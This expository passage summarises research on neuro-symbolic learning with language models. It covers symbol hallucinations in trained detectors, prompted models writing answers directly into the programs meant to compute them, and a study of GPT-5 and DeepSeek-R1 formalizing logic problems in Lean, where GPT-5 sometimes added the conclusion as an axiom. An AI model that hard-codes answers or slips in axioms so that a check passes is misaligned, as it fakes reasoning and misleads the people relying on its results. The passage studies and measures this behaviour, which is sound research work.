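Language models can extract features without training on the task's labels. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared trained detectors with prompted models on five tasks, using programs written by people. The best trained system was 11 to 31 points more accurate than the best prompted one on three tasks, and 15 and 39 points less accurate on the other two.

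Scallop trains its detector through the program, while Gemini 2.0 Flash is a prompted model. To find out why training sometimes beat prompting, they took the questions that Scallop answered correctly and Gemini answered incorrectly, and checked Scallop's features.

| Task | Share of Scallop's correct answers with correct features |
|---|---|
| Family relationships described in text | 0% |
| Questions about rendered objects | 14% |
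| Plant species from leaf photographs | 16% |

Stein and colleagues call these errors *symbol hallucinations*. The term covers reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is imperfect and only wrong features lead to the right answer. In one family story, Gemini extracted the right facts, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop got the answer by inventing the fact that Benjamin is the son of Timothy.

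Despite the name, the hallucinations came from the trained detector, not the language model. The percentages do not estimate how often Scallop is wrong overall, because the sample contains only questions on which the prompted model failed and so favours cases with hard images or a faulty program. People judged the leaves' features from the photographs, and their agreement on texture was close to chance.

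A prompted model's features do not depend on the program, but that advantage disappears if a builder uses the task's labels to choose the rules. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), for example, uses a vision-language model to supply the features, then searches for the program that best separates a few positive and negative images. With so few images, several programs may fit them.

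### Programs and axioms written by language models

When a language model writes the program as well, the program may do no reasoning. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) examined a common method in which the model writes a new program for each question. On tasks suited to programming, the model wrote the answer directly into more than half of the programs. In one program's comments, it counted the large objects in an image, then it wrote the totals into the code. The program ran without error but gave the wrong answer.

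Stein and colleagues' own method first has the model list the relevant objects and facts, then makes it rewrite any program that fails checks for problems such as hard-coded answers. This reduced the number of hard-coded programs by up to 75.6 percent. On a set of difficult tasks, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the questions where the method had replaced a hard-coded answer. However, the checks cover the form of the program, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the list of facts is faithful.

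Formal proof has the same gap, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies that a proof follows from its axioms but not that the axioms match the English problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. The models had to translate the premises into axioms and prove or refute a conclusion in Lean.

When the models wrote the axioms and proof together, they usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Kim and colleagues classified 124 wrong answers and found that 95 rested on a faithful translation. This is some evidence against manipulation that looks deliberate, but a sample of wrong answers can't include right answers reached for the wrong reasons. They also sampled correct answers, though they relied on another language model to judge them.

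The results changed when the models had to settle on the axioms before starting the proof. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Such additions can be found by comparing the axioms from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, and its errors were in the original translation, so they can't be found this way.

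One problem required a link between winning at a place and winning an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion, so the proof was valid but circular. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then reported the answer as uncertain.

*FaithformBench* (2026) classifies translation errors by their effect. A translation can make a valid step false, make an invalid step true, or change the meaning in some other way. The second kind, which it calls *silent correction*, is especially hard to notice because the formal version passes the check even though the original reasoning is wrong.

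Newer models still do not detect such errors reliably. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) asked models to match each part of a mathematical text to its formal version and judge whether the two meant the same thing. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 for finding defects, at 47.8 percent, and found every defect in only 34.3 percent of the faulty items. A builder who uses a language model to check translations therefore still needs people to compare a random sample of them with the original text.
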